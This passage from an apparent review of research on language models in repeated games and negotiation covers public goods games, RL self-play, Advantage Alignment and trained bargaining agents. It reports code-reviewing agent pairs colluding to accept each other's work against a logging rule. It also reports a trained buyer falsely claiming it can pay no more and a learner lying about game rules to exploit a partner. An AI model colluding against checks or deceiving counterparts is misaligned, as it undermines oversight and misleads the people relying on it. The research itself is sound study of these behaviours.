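The 32-billion-parameter model is a fairer test because it directed more punishment at low contributors. Players received about 0.25 less punishment for each extra token they contributed. If Teo's measure counts punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, a player who contributed one more token gave up 0.6 tokens but avoided losing about 0.75. Contributing more would then have been slightly profitable, yet final contributions fell from 8.01 tokens to 7.50. The half-token drop may be chance, but contributions showed no sign of the large increase seen in people.

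The same model did respond to the length of the game. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round than when the game had a fixed end, which is the direction repeated-game theory predicts. But when told that a round was the last, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one sampling temperature. Teo concludes that it retrieves a level of cooperation that suits the general type of game rather than working out how much to contribute in the current round. The smaller models didn't respond to the length of the game. Qwen 2.5 is an old family of models, and Teo notes that a benchmark of more capable ones found defection in the last round.

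Retaliation was also weak in the prisoner's dilemmas that Han and colleagues ran. In four of their five models, a partner's cooperation in one round raised the model's own cooperation in the next by only 14 to 24 points. In the fifth, Qwen, it lowered cooperation by almost 10 points. In all five, the model's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. In self-play, such models would at first face little consistent punishment for defecting.

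### Collusion that outlasts its reward

An agent may form a habit in response to a payoff and keep the habit after the payoff is gone. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) looked for this in pairs of agents that check each other's code. A rule forbade each agent to accept its partner's work without seeing the complete log of the partner's tests. The logs were far too long for the agents' 200-character messages, so obeying the rule meant rejecting everything. But each agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the actual quality of the work, which usually made accepting more profitable.

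Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under several conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
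| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the collusion, since pairs that never received it didn't collude once in ten episodes. Once the reward stopped, the agents earned nothing for either verdict, so a payoff-maximizing agent would have been indifferent between them. The written rule should then have led it to reject, but most pairs kept colluding.

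The penalty is a clearer test because, with it, rejecting never scores worse than accepting. Accepting sound work now earns 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as rejecting it, while accepting faulty work loses 10 points and rejecting it earns 10. DeepSeek's pairs still accepted every time. This may be because the agents saw only that their reward was lower and had just four episodes to discover why. The audit message gave them the reason by naming the violation. It worked well on GPT-6-Luna but had only a modest effect on the other two models.

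When Cahyono lifted the character limit so that complete logs would fit, and planted faulty work, the agents with a history of collusion accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they weren't simply repeating the word "accept". They seem to have learned from their own records that a summary was good enough evidence. When a fresh agent replaced one member of a pair after the reward had stopped, the fresh agent always rejected, while its partner still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. Collusion between simple pricing programs, by contrast, tends to break down when one of them meets a new rival.

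Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, so the rates may overstate how persistent collusion usually is. The agents' habit of colluding was stored in the text of their past interactions, and deleting that text removed it. Reinforcement learning stores habits in the network's weights, so deleting an agent's memory doesn't remove them.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

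Reasoning models are language models trained, largely with reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. They might therefore offer an early hint of how reinforcement learning affects cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary language models in a public goods game with seven players and 15 rounds. In each round, every player first chose between two groups, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Players then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot.

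The researchers called a player a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The four ordinary models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) never did this. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini did it 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. o3-mini did it 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30% of the time at high. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini's high setting each come from a single game.

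These numbers can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the two sets of models also differ in size, training data and, in some cases, developer. The ordinary models have also had reinforcement learning, usually to make their answers more helpful. The three versions of o3-mini are one trained model at different settings, so differences in training can't explain why their free-riding ranged from 0% to 30%.

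Reasoning training also differs from game training because it mostly rewards correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where no partner can retaliate. A model might learn from it to look for the textbook rational move, and then free-ride in a public goods game because the textbook answer is to do so.

Free-riding also doesn't show that a model is payoff-responsive. In groups of identical agents, it wasn't profitable. o1-mini earned an average of about 40 tokens per round, compared with about 48 for GPT-4o. Weak evidence suggests that punishment mattered to o1-mini. Across all its decisions, it joined the group with punishment 28% of the time and contributed at least 15 tokens 24% of the time. When it explained contributing nothing in the other group, it mentioned the lack of enforcement. An agent that cooperated only where others could punish it would produce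 similar figures. But these averages don't show that the high contributions came from the group with punishment, and o1-mini chose its own group. Randomly assigning agents to the two groups would give a clearer test of whether punishment affects contributions.

### How the models do on the four tests

These models had no training game, so the test of earning more in it doesn't apply. They pass half of the test of changing only the payoffs, because they often move in the profitable direction when cooperating costs less or a fine becomes large. They mostly fail the other half, because many of them move just as far when an experimenter rewords a rule, changes a persona or multiplies every number by a constant, none of which should affect a payoff-responsive agent. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B are steadier, but they follow the purchasing rule almost regardless of what it costs them, so they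 are obedient rather than deterrable.

None of the experiments fully tested whether a model holds back because of future punishment, since none swapped a partner that retaliates for one that doesn't. The closest evidence is mixed. Qwen 2.5 did not respond to punishment by other players, while some purchasing agents responded strongly to news of a fine.

These models had no special training on any of the games, so the remaining test is whether a response in one setting carries over to another, and often it doesn't. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a rule backed by a large fine when the rule was a command, but mostly ignored the fine when the rule came with permission to disobey.

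This makes the effect of game training easy to misjudge. Changing one line of the prompt moved Qwen3's cooperation by 73 points, so comparing a model before and after training requires identical prompts, preferably in several versions. Rescaling the payoffs is also a useful control. If training teaches a model to compare payoffs, the model should respond more to a larger deposit and less to a change of units.

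## Language models trained on repeated social dilemmas

Sandholm and Crites found in 1996 that small neural networks learning from their own rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to learn to always defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a training method with which pairs of agents mostly learned tit-for-tat instead.

Unlike those networks, which started from random weights, language models start with cooperative habits learned from human text and their developers' earlier training. Piche and colleagues tested whether models would keep these habits when each was trained only on its own reward. Every model family they tested lost them.

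### Three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labels the actions A and B and never names the game, which makes it harder for a model to repeat material about the dilemma from its training data.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values, which change every round. Each player claims some number of each item. If the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims, so if both players claim all ten hats, each gets five. The players earn the most in total if each item goes to whoever values it more, but in any single round, claiming everything always earns a player more than claiming less.

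The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so players have to learn each other's hands to know what the coins are worth. Each sends one message and then claims a share of the coins. The game reveals both hands and both claims before the next round, which exposes any lie.

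If the players are honest and the one with the losing hand claims nothing, the winner of each round gets 100 points and the loser gets 0. Since the hands even out over time, each player averages 50. If both always claim everything, the winner gets 50 and the loser 5, for an average of 27.5. A player with a losing hand who claims all the coins therefore gains 5 points and lowers its partner's score by 50.

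### What the models learned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using self-play and a version of GRPO. The algorithm plays several games from the same random seed, so the hands or item values are identical and only the players' choices differ. For each turn, it adds up the discounted reward the player earned from then on, without counting the partner's, and subtracts the average for the same turn in the other games. Training makes the player's words in that turn more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

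Every model ended at the payoffs of greedy play, which means defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and claiming everything in the two splitting games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with higher payoffs, which gradually fell to that level. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play.

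Training put little or no penalty on drifting from the starting model's behavior. The penalty coefficient was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in the other games.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. They had stopped claiming fewer because doing so lost them points. Training didn't favor lying, though, because a lie earns no more than the truth if the partner will claim ten coins whatever it is told.

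### Defection was not the only equilibrium

If players know which round is last, backward induction predicts defection in every round. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes this about its own fixed-length games. A model that defects in such a game may just be playing the equilibrium.

That explanation doesn't fit the drift well. The Split No-Comm prompt mentions only "multiple" rounds, although a model could learn from experience that there are always ten. Piche and colleagues also compared games of fixed and random length and found no difference. With their discount factor of 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma, two grim-trigger players are also in equilibrium, because that requires a discount factor of only 0.5.

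The earlier work on small networks gives clearer evidence on this point. Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with no last round and a discount factor of 0.96, well above the threshold, which was again 0.5. Mutual cooperation paid −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Ordinary learners still averaged −1.98 per round and defected whatever had happened in the previous round.

In Trust-and-Split, a fairly mild threat would have been enough to sustain cooperation. The most a player can gain in one round is 10 points, by lying about a losing hand and persuading its partner to claim nothing. If the partner then claims everything for the rest of the game, the liar loses an average of 22.5 points in each later round. Cooperation is therefore the better choice at any discount factor above about 0.31, and the models were trained at 0.96. They became greedy because their partners, which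 were copies of themselves, didn't punish greed, as the theory of independent learning predicts.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA gets around this by changing an agent's network weights to earn more against its partner as it will be after the partner's next learning update, whereas an ordinary learner adjusts to the partner as it is now. If punishing a defection pushes the partner's update toward cooperation, LOLA counts that effect as a benefit of punishing. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in Foerster and colleagues' game, close to the −1 for constant cooperation.

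According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. They instead adapted a cheaper method, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It keeps the ordinary update but changes how much credit each turn receives:

credit = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

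- **Aₜ** is the agent's own advantage in round t. On its own, this is the credit that GRPO uses.
- **The sum in brackets** adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most because the discount factor γ is below 1. It is negative if the agent has recently done badly, for example because its partner cheated it.
- **Bₜ** is the partner's advantage in round t. It is positive if the round went better than average for the partner.
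- **β** sets the weight of the added term. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantage was −1 in the previous round and zero before that. The bracket is −0.9. If the agent takes an action that gives its partner an advantage of −1, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−1) × (−0.9), or about +0.4, so training encourages the retaliation. If the agent's previous advantage had been +1, the added term for the same action would have been about −0.4. The term rewards an agent for helping its partner after doing well and for hurting its partner after doing badly, which is close to tit-for-tat.

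Duque and colleagues derived the term by assuming that the partner chooses actions by the logit rule, with β measuring how strongly payoffs affect its choices. This rule is the anchored formula with β = 1/λ and an anchor that favors no action. At β = 0, the partner is assumed to ignore payoffs, so punishing it would not change its choices and the term is zero. Piche and colleagues chose β by trying different values. If β is too large, an agent can gain credit by making its own results worse.

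The method requires access to the partner's rewards during training, but not afterward. The agents also played half their games against saved earlier versions of themselves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with copies of themselves, compared with 1.0 when the researchers set β to zero. Two players who both cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would average 2.8, so these agents can't have defected often in the last round.

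The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The reciprocators are Qwen-2.5-7B models trained with Advantage Alignment. The greedy agents were trained on their own reward, and the cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
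| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocator | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent earns slightly more than a cooperator would when playing against a cooperator, but less than a reciprocator would when playing against a reciprocator (30.0 points versus 41.6). Against a greedy agent, a reciprocator scores only 1.3 points less than another greedy agent would.

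In Trust-and-Split, the reciprocators' apparent exploitation of unconditional cooperators probably comes from failed training runs. Piche and colleagues describe the reciprocators as partly exploiting these cooperators, and the fifth row suggests the same, but two of the eight runs had failed and produced greedy agents. If those two scored like the greedy agents in the table, the other six averaged about 43 points against cooperators, and the cooperators averaged about 44.

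The gap looks more genuine in Split No-Comm. Reciprocators earned 134 points per round and cooperators earned 102.7. Removing two greedy runs in the same way changes these figures to roughly 131 and 114. The agents took more from partners who never retaliate, as expected under deterrence theory, though the difference is modest.

The failed runs may have had a technical cause. Their networks developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, and the agents increasingly failed to follow the required answer format. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text, so the successes are limited to one model family.

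Simpler remedies didn't work as well. When the researchers told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the splitting games. Varied partners weren't enough either, since every run with β at zero became greedy even though the agents still played against their earlier selves. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from partner variety alone, but many of their randomly drawn strategies respond to what the agent does. Earlier versions of a model that never learned to retaliate vary much less in how they respond.

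### Training against a fixed partner

DeepMind's learned deviator, the Diplomacy agent that mostly kept its contracts with partners that punish, relied on two measures of risk and gain that its designers chose. In a comparable experiment by Piche and colleagues, a language model had to learn the consequences of cheating from its reward alone. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO against a partner whose weights never changed, so the model only had to find a best response to that partner.

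The first partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, the learner did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their scores kept widening. The researchers repeated the run three times.

The learner got some of these gains by lying about which hand won, though not about which hand it held. With scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. Anyone who knows the rules can spot this lie, but GPT-OSS-120B accepted it, and its written reasoning dealt with arithmetic rather than the possibility of deception. The learner also began to exploit GPT-5 nano, a smaller OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, though the cost of using that model limited the experiment to one run.

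Models trained against copies of themselves had told the truth about their hands, but only because lying didn't increase their reward. This learner, trained on the same kind of reward, learned to lie because its partner acted on what it was told.

Piche and colleagues then trained a new learner against a frozen reciprocator. Over eight runs, the learner failed to earn more by exploiting its partner and learned to cooperate instead. The partner's retaliation was enough to produce this cooperation, even though the learner was still trained to maximize its own reward, without the term that encourages reciprocity.

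A partner's retaliation can change which claims training reinforces in Trust-and-Split. Suppose the learner has a losing hand in round 3 and claims all ten coins, gaining 5 points. A reciprocating partner might then claim all the coins in round 4. The learner would lose 50 points if it has the winning hand in that round and nothing otherwise, or 25 points on average. GRPO counts later rewards toward the round-3 claim, discounted by 0.96 per round, so the claim is worth 5 − 24 = −19 points compared with cooperating, and training makes it less likely. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the same claim is worth +5 points and training makes it more likely.

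Retaliation during training deters the learner from making greedy claims, even if the learner doesn't foresee it. The learner has been retaliated against in many games, and the algorithm has traced the loss back to the greedy claim. This works only if the developer's discount factor gives later rounds enough weight. In the example, at any value below 0.2, the retaliation would count for less than the 5-point gain, and the learner would become greedy even against a partner that always retaliated once.

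It also works only while the agent is learning. In the last row of the table, reciprocators met greedy agents whose training was over, and the greedy agents averaged 30.0 points per round. A greedy agent averages 52.5 points in a round where it exploits an honest partner, and 27.5 in a round where both players claim everything. One round of the first kind followed by nine of the second gives an average of exactly 30.0.

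The greedy agents therefore seem to have kept claiming everything while their partners punished them. They could probably have stopped the punishment by cooperating, because in a game that Piche and colleagues reproduce, a reciprocator answered a greedy claim with one of its own and went back to cooperating after its partner did. The greedy agents instead earned about 20 points less per round than they would have under mutual cooperation. This evidence suggests that punishment could not deter them, although the same training method had produced cooperation when punishment came early enough to shape the agents' behavior.

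The cooperative learner may be equally inflexible. It stopped playing greedily because greedy play lowered its score, but by the end of training it may cooperate with any partner. This could be tested by forcing it to claim all the coins once against a partner that never retaliates, then checking whether it goes back to cooperating.

The last round is a less useful test here than in the prisoner's dilemma. A payoff-maximizing learner that knew the game's length would claim all the coins in round 10 if it had a losing hand. This would gain 2.5 points on average in a game worth about 500, which is probably too small a gain to affect training. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last round against a cooperative partner gains 2 points on a total of 30.

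### Steering a partner that is still learning

An agent that adjusts to punishment during training can also be led to accept bad deals. Garcia Segura and colleagues studied this with pairs of Gemma-2-2B models (about 2 billion parameters each). They trained the models with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates future reward with an added part of the network instead of comparing groups of games. The models played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and gave each move as a single letter.

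When both models trained on their own reward, all five runs ended in mutual defection, with each model earning 1.00 points per round. This happened even though PPO penalized drift from the original model, with a starting coefficient of 0.2.

As in Piche and colleagues' games, defection wasn't the only equilibrium. The prompt contained the payoffs and the previous round's moves but no round number, so a model couldn't identify the last round. Against a tit-for-tat partner, constant cooperation earns 60 points over the 20 rounds, while constant defection earns 23 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19). When players have only this information, it is an equilibrium for both to play tit-for-tat.

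The researchers then replaced one of the two learners with a shaper, trained by a method they call ShapeLLM. The remaining learner updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games in a row and trained on its total reward from all of them, so if its moves in the first game changed what the learner did in the fourth, its reward reflected that change. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred across those games.

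| | Shaper's points per round | Learner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up almost always cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until little was left. The extra information in the prompt doesn't explain the result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar running count within each game, both players still ended up defecting.

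This outcome is a failure of payoff-responsiveness, because the learner was earning 0.10 points per round and could have earned about 1 by defecting. A likely reason is that it rarely tried defecting. Earlier in training, cooperating had brought some cooperation in return, so the learner came to cooperate nearly every time. As the shaper cooperated less, the learner defected too rarely to learn that defecting now scored higher. A supplier trained this way might keep delivering to a customer that had stopped paying.

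The result was different in Chicken, where each player either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets 2 points. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both go straight, each loses 5. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the learner came to swerve almost every time. Here the learner did find its best response, since 1 point is better than −5. It was responding to payoffs, but swerving was its best option only because the shaper went straight.

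For the third row of the table, the researchers raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6, which is more than the 4 it could get by defecting on a cooperator. The shaper then led the learner to mutual cooperation, so the same method can produce a fair bargain or an exploitative one, depending on what the shaper gains from each.

### Whether the payoffs ever changed

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each payoff table, so the altered reward doesn't show whether the shapers responded to the payoffs or each memorized a strategy for its own table.

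Payoffs did vary within training in the two splitting games, where an item or coin could be worth 1 or 10 points. But claiming everything earns more in the current round at either value, so a model that faced no punishment didn't need to use the values. Consistent with this, the greedy models bid the maximum even for the items worth least to them. The reciprocators did use the values, and in most runs they learned to claim close to ten coins with a winning hand and close to none with a losing one. That makes them sensitive to which player benefits more from the coins, which is different from being sensitive to how much they would gain by cheating.

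Planning wouldn't necessarily make an agent respond to changed payoffs. One of the two algorithms that Weis and colleagues tested chooses each move with a version of the anchored formula, estimating payoffs by simulating the rest of the game. The simulated rewards come from a network trained on only one payoff table. If the table changed, the agent would probably keep planning for the old one until it was retrained.

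One small change to Trust-and-Split would allow a direct test. If each coin were worth 9 points instead of 1 to the player with the losing hand, that player would gain 45 points by claiming all the coins against an honest partner. The partner's harshest possible retaliation, claiming every coin from then on, would lower the player's average from 50 to 47.5 points per round. After a first-round breach, the player would therefore lose only 22.5 points over the remaining nine rounds.

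A learner trained against a reciprocator with the original payoffs should therefore switch to greed when it reads the new ones, if it is comparing payoffs. If it keeps cooperating, it learned a habit from the reciprocator. Fairer training would mix both sets of payoffs from the start, so that neither cooperation nor greed was always the best choice.

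## Language models trained to negotiate and to play hidden-role games

An agent trained on a single payoff table can do well without reading it. That is harder in bargaining, because the agent's budget or cost usually changes between deals and the best price depends on it. Training on bargaining should therefore make agents more payoff-responsive than training on a fixed dilemma does. In several experiments it has made them much tougher bargainers, but nobody has properly tested whether their offers change with their own costs and budgets.

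An early example is *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017). They trained small networks to imitate people dividing books, hats and balls over text chat, then rewarded a network for the points it earned against a frozen imitator. The rewarded agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed this trick, and training presumably reinforced it because it led to better deals.

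### What the rewards pay for

Four studies from 2026 applied the same idea to much larger models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products taken from Amazon listings. Several of the same researchers then trained that model to sell one product to whichever of three buyers would pay most, in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to both buy and sell. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) compared four Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to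 ten terms.

In each study, a program computes the reward from the outcome, so no person or model has to judge the conversation. The surplus in the table is the gap between the most the buyer can pay and the least the seller can accept.

| Trained agent | Reward for a deal | No deal | Other rewards and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer (Liu and colleagues) | (budget − price) / surplus | 0 | −1 for bidding over budget or breaking the message format |
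| Seller facing three buyers (Liu and colleagues) | (price − cost) / (list price − cost), at most 1 | 0 | −1 for offering to sell below cost or breaking the format |
| Buyer or seller (Bergemann and colleagues) | Share of the surplus | 0 | Up to 1.5 for valid commands and consistent offers |
| Contract seller (Tabacof and Joglekar) | Contract's value to the seller, from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | Up to −0.05 for malformed messages and −0.05 for slowness |

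### A bottle of cologne

One product from Liu and colleagues' test set, a cologne with a list price of $70, illustrates what the buyer learned. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so a deal would create a surplus of $32.76 for them to divide. Neither knows the other's limit.

Before training, the model opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56 and admitted that this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the model's reward was (56 − 56)/32.76 = 0. After training, the model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher," although it could have gone $26 higher. The seller accepted, and the model's reward was 26/32.76, or 0.79.

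Here the reward shapes the agent's words as well as its prices, whereas CICERO's language model only imitated people. The game doesn't penalize the buyer for making a false claim about its budget, because the seller never learns the truth.

The buyer's behavior changed in four phases over 60 training updates. In the first 12 updates, its opening offers fell sharply from near its budget, and its share of the surplus rose. By about update 20, it was opening so low that many sellers refused to deal, and its average reward stopped rising. It then raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. After update 30, it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of the deals that could benefit both sides. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its growing skill at persuasion, although they did not separate the effect of its words from the effect of the sequence of prices it offered.

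On 128 products it had not trained on, the buyer's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. Training had taught the buyer to risk losing a deal for a better price. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, but it earned a higher average reward (0.41 against 0.18).

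### When reinforcement learning gives back the gains

Bergemann and colleagues separated imitation from reinforcement learning. Their models first learned to copy negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1, whose weights stayed fixed. These are the results against GPT-4.1 when a profitable deal was possible:

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
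|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of surplus in completed deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller: deals completed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

After learning by imitation to hold out for better terms, the models went back to settling when trained with reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward, which is always zero for walking away and usually positive for closing a deal.

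That explanation fits the 14B seller. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99% of possible deals and took 40.2% of the surplus in each on average, or about 40% across all possible deals. The imitation-trained sellers took between 51% and 68%, depending on the price tier, but even at 68%, a seller that completes 49.3% of deals averages only 34% across all of them. Settling more often was more profitable, so this seller did move toward maximizing its payoff.

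Reinforcement learning lowered the economic part of the 8B buyer's reward. After imitation, the buyer closed about 70% of possible deals and took 40.8% of the surplus in them, or an average of 28% across all possible deals. After reinforcement learning, it took only 20.4% per deal, so it would have earned less than before even if it had closed every one. One possible reason is that the reward offered 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers but at most 1 for surplus.

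The reward also failed to discourage sales at a loss, because its economic part was zero whether the seller walked away or sold below its minimum price. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B seller made such sales to GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained with, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%.

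Liu and colleagues' seller lost a full point for the same mistake. It broke its cost limit in about a quarter of training episodes at first, and in about 0.5% within 12 updates. The two sellers differ in size and in other ways, but the contrast fits the theory that training can teach an agent to protect a deposit only if losing it lowers the agent's reward.

### Small sellers

Tabacof and Joglekar trained all their sellers with the same method and tested them in 1,152 negotiations against two models the sellers had not trained with, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Scores range from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's ideal contract.

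| Seller | Score before training | Gain at the standard learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard rate, training did not improve the smallest seller's score. Its contracts became slightly better, but it closed 91% of deals instead of 94%, and the two effects canceled out. The model appears to have barely changed, since the training logs show a divergence from its starting policy of 0.009, compared with 0.049 for the largest model. All four sellers had the same anchor strength, so the anchored formula alone would not predict this difference. The formula describes where training ends up if it runs long enough, and the smallest model was still close to its starting policy.

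The trend with size is uncertain because each size had only one training run at each rate, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the larger ones. The trained 12B seller scored 0.601, higher than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) as sellers, but it had been slightly ahead of both before training.

The 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate raised its overall score by 0.050, gaining 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra but nothing against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training partners had all been GPT models, so it had probably learned what GPT buyers would accept. When negotiations failed, it had typically refused to concede for all twelve of its turns. More than 90% of its messages also contained stray fragments of code.

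### Whether offers follow costs and budgets

A payoff-maximizing buyer weighs a lower price against the risk of losing the deal. Suppose a seller has a 90% chance of accepting $30 and a 60% chance of accepting $25. For a buyer with a $56 budget, offering $30 is worth 0.9 × $26 = $23.40 on average, and offering $25 is worth 0.6 × $31 = $18.60. If the budget is $32, the same offers are worth $1.80 and $4.20. The buyer should offer more when its budget is higher, because it has more to lose if the deal fails. A seller with a higher cost has less to lose, so it should hold out for a higher price.

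The penalty for no deal should matter too. Suppose a seller can accept a contract worth 0.5 or hold out for one worth 0.6. If failing to reach a deal is worth 0, holding out has the higher expected payoff when its chance of success is above 83%. If failing is worth −0.3, the chance has to be above 89%.

None of the four studies changed only one of these numbers while keeping the product and partner the same, so the evidence on budgets and costs is indirect. No study varied the penalty for no deal.

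Liu and colleagues' buyer agent went over budget in 10.4% of test negotiations before training and 0.1% afterward. The budget differs from product to product, so the agent must be taking it into account. But staying within a budget is simpler than adjusting offers below it, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning never went over budget even without this training.

Bergemann and colleagues sorted their results by the buyer's budget. Against o3-mini, the 14B buyer before training took 4.7% of the surplus when its budget was in the lowest fifth and 26.5% when it was in the highest. Imitation narrowed that gap from 22 percentage points to 9, apparently because the buyer had learned to scale its offers to the item's value. Reinforcement learning widened it back to 22. Each group contained different products, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but reinforcement learning did not improve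 the scaling.

The seller with three buyers looks more impressive. Its average reward on test products was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1 at high reasoning, and 99.5% of its deals were with the richest buyer. In one example, it was selling a stroller accessory that cost it $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. It told buyers it could not go below the list price, waited for one to raise its offer, and sold at $32.50. The untrained model sold the same item for $19.

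A fixed habit of repeating the list price to every buyer could explain much of this. In training, one buyer could always pay at least the full list price, while the other two could pay at most 80% of it, so a seller with this habit will find the richest buyer without comparing budgets.

Liu and colleagues also tested the seller with five buyers, whose budgets were drawn uniformly from 40% to 115% of the list price. Its reward was 0.54, still higher than GPT-5.1's 0.40, but it closed only 71% of deals, while GPT-5.1 closed 95%. Each buyer has a 20% chance of being able to pay the list price, so the chance that at least one of the five can is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The seller's deal rate is therefore close to what it would get by rarely going much below the list price. The match may be a coincidence, since the seller did accept less in some deals. A payoff-maximizing seller would lower its price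 once it was clear that no buyer could pay the list price.

The clearest sign of payoff-responsiveness comes from Tabacof and Joglekar's contract negotiations. A seller always wants more on terms such as price, so it can gain there simply by being tougher. For other terms, such as optional extras, the experimenters drew new seller preferences for each negotiation, so the seller can gain only by reading its preferences. Seller models of every size gained on this second kind of term, by 0.015 to 0.018 at the standard learning rate. These gains are small, and in the two larger models at least three quarters of the total improvement came from terms like price.

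### Hidden-role games

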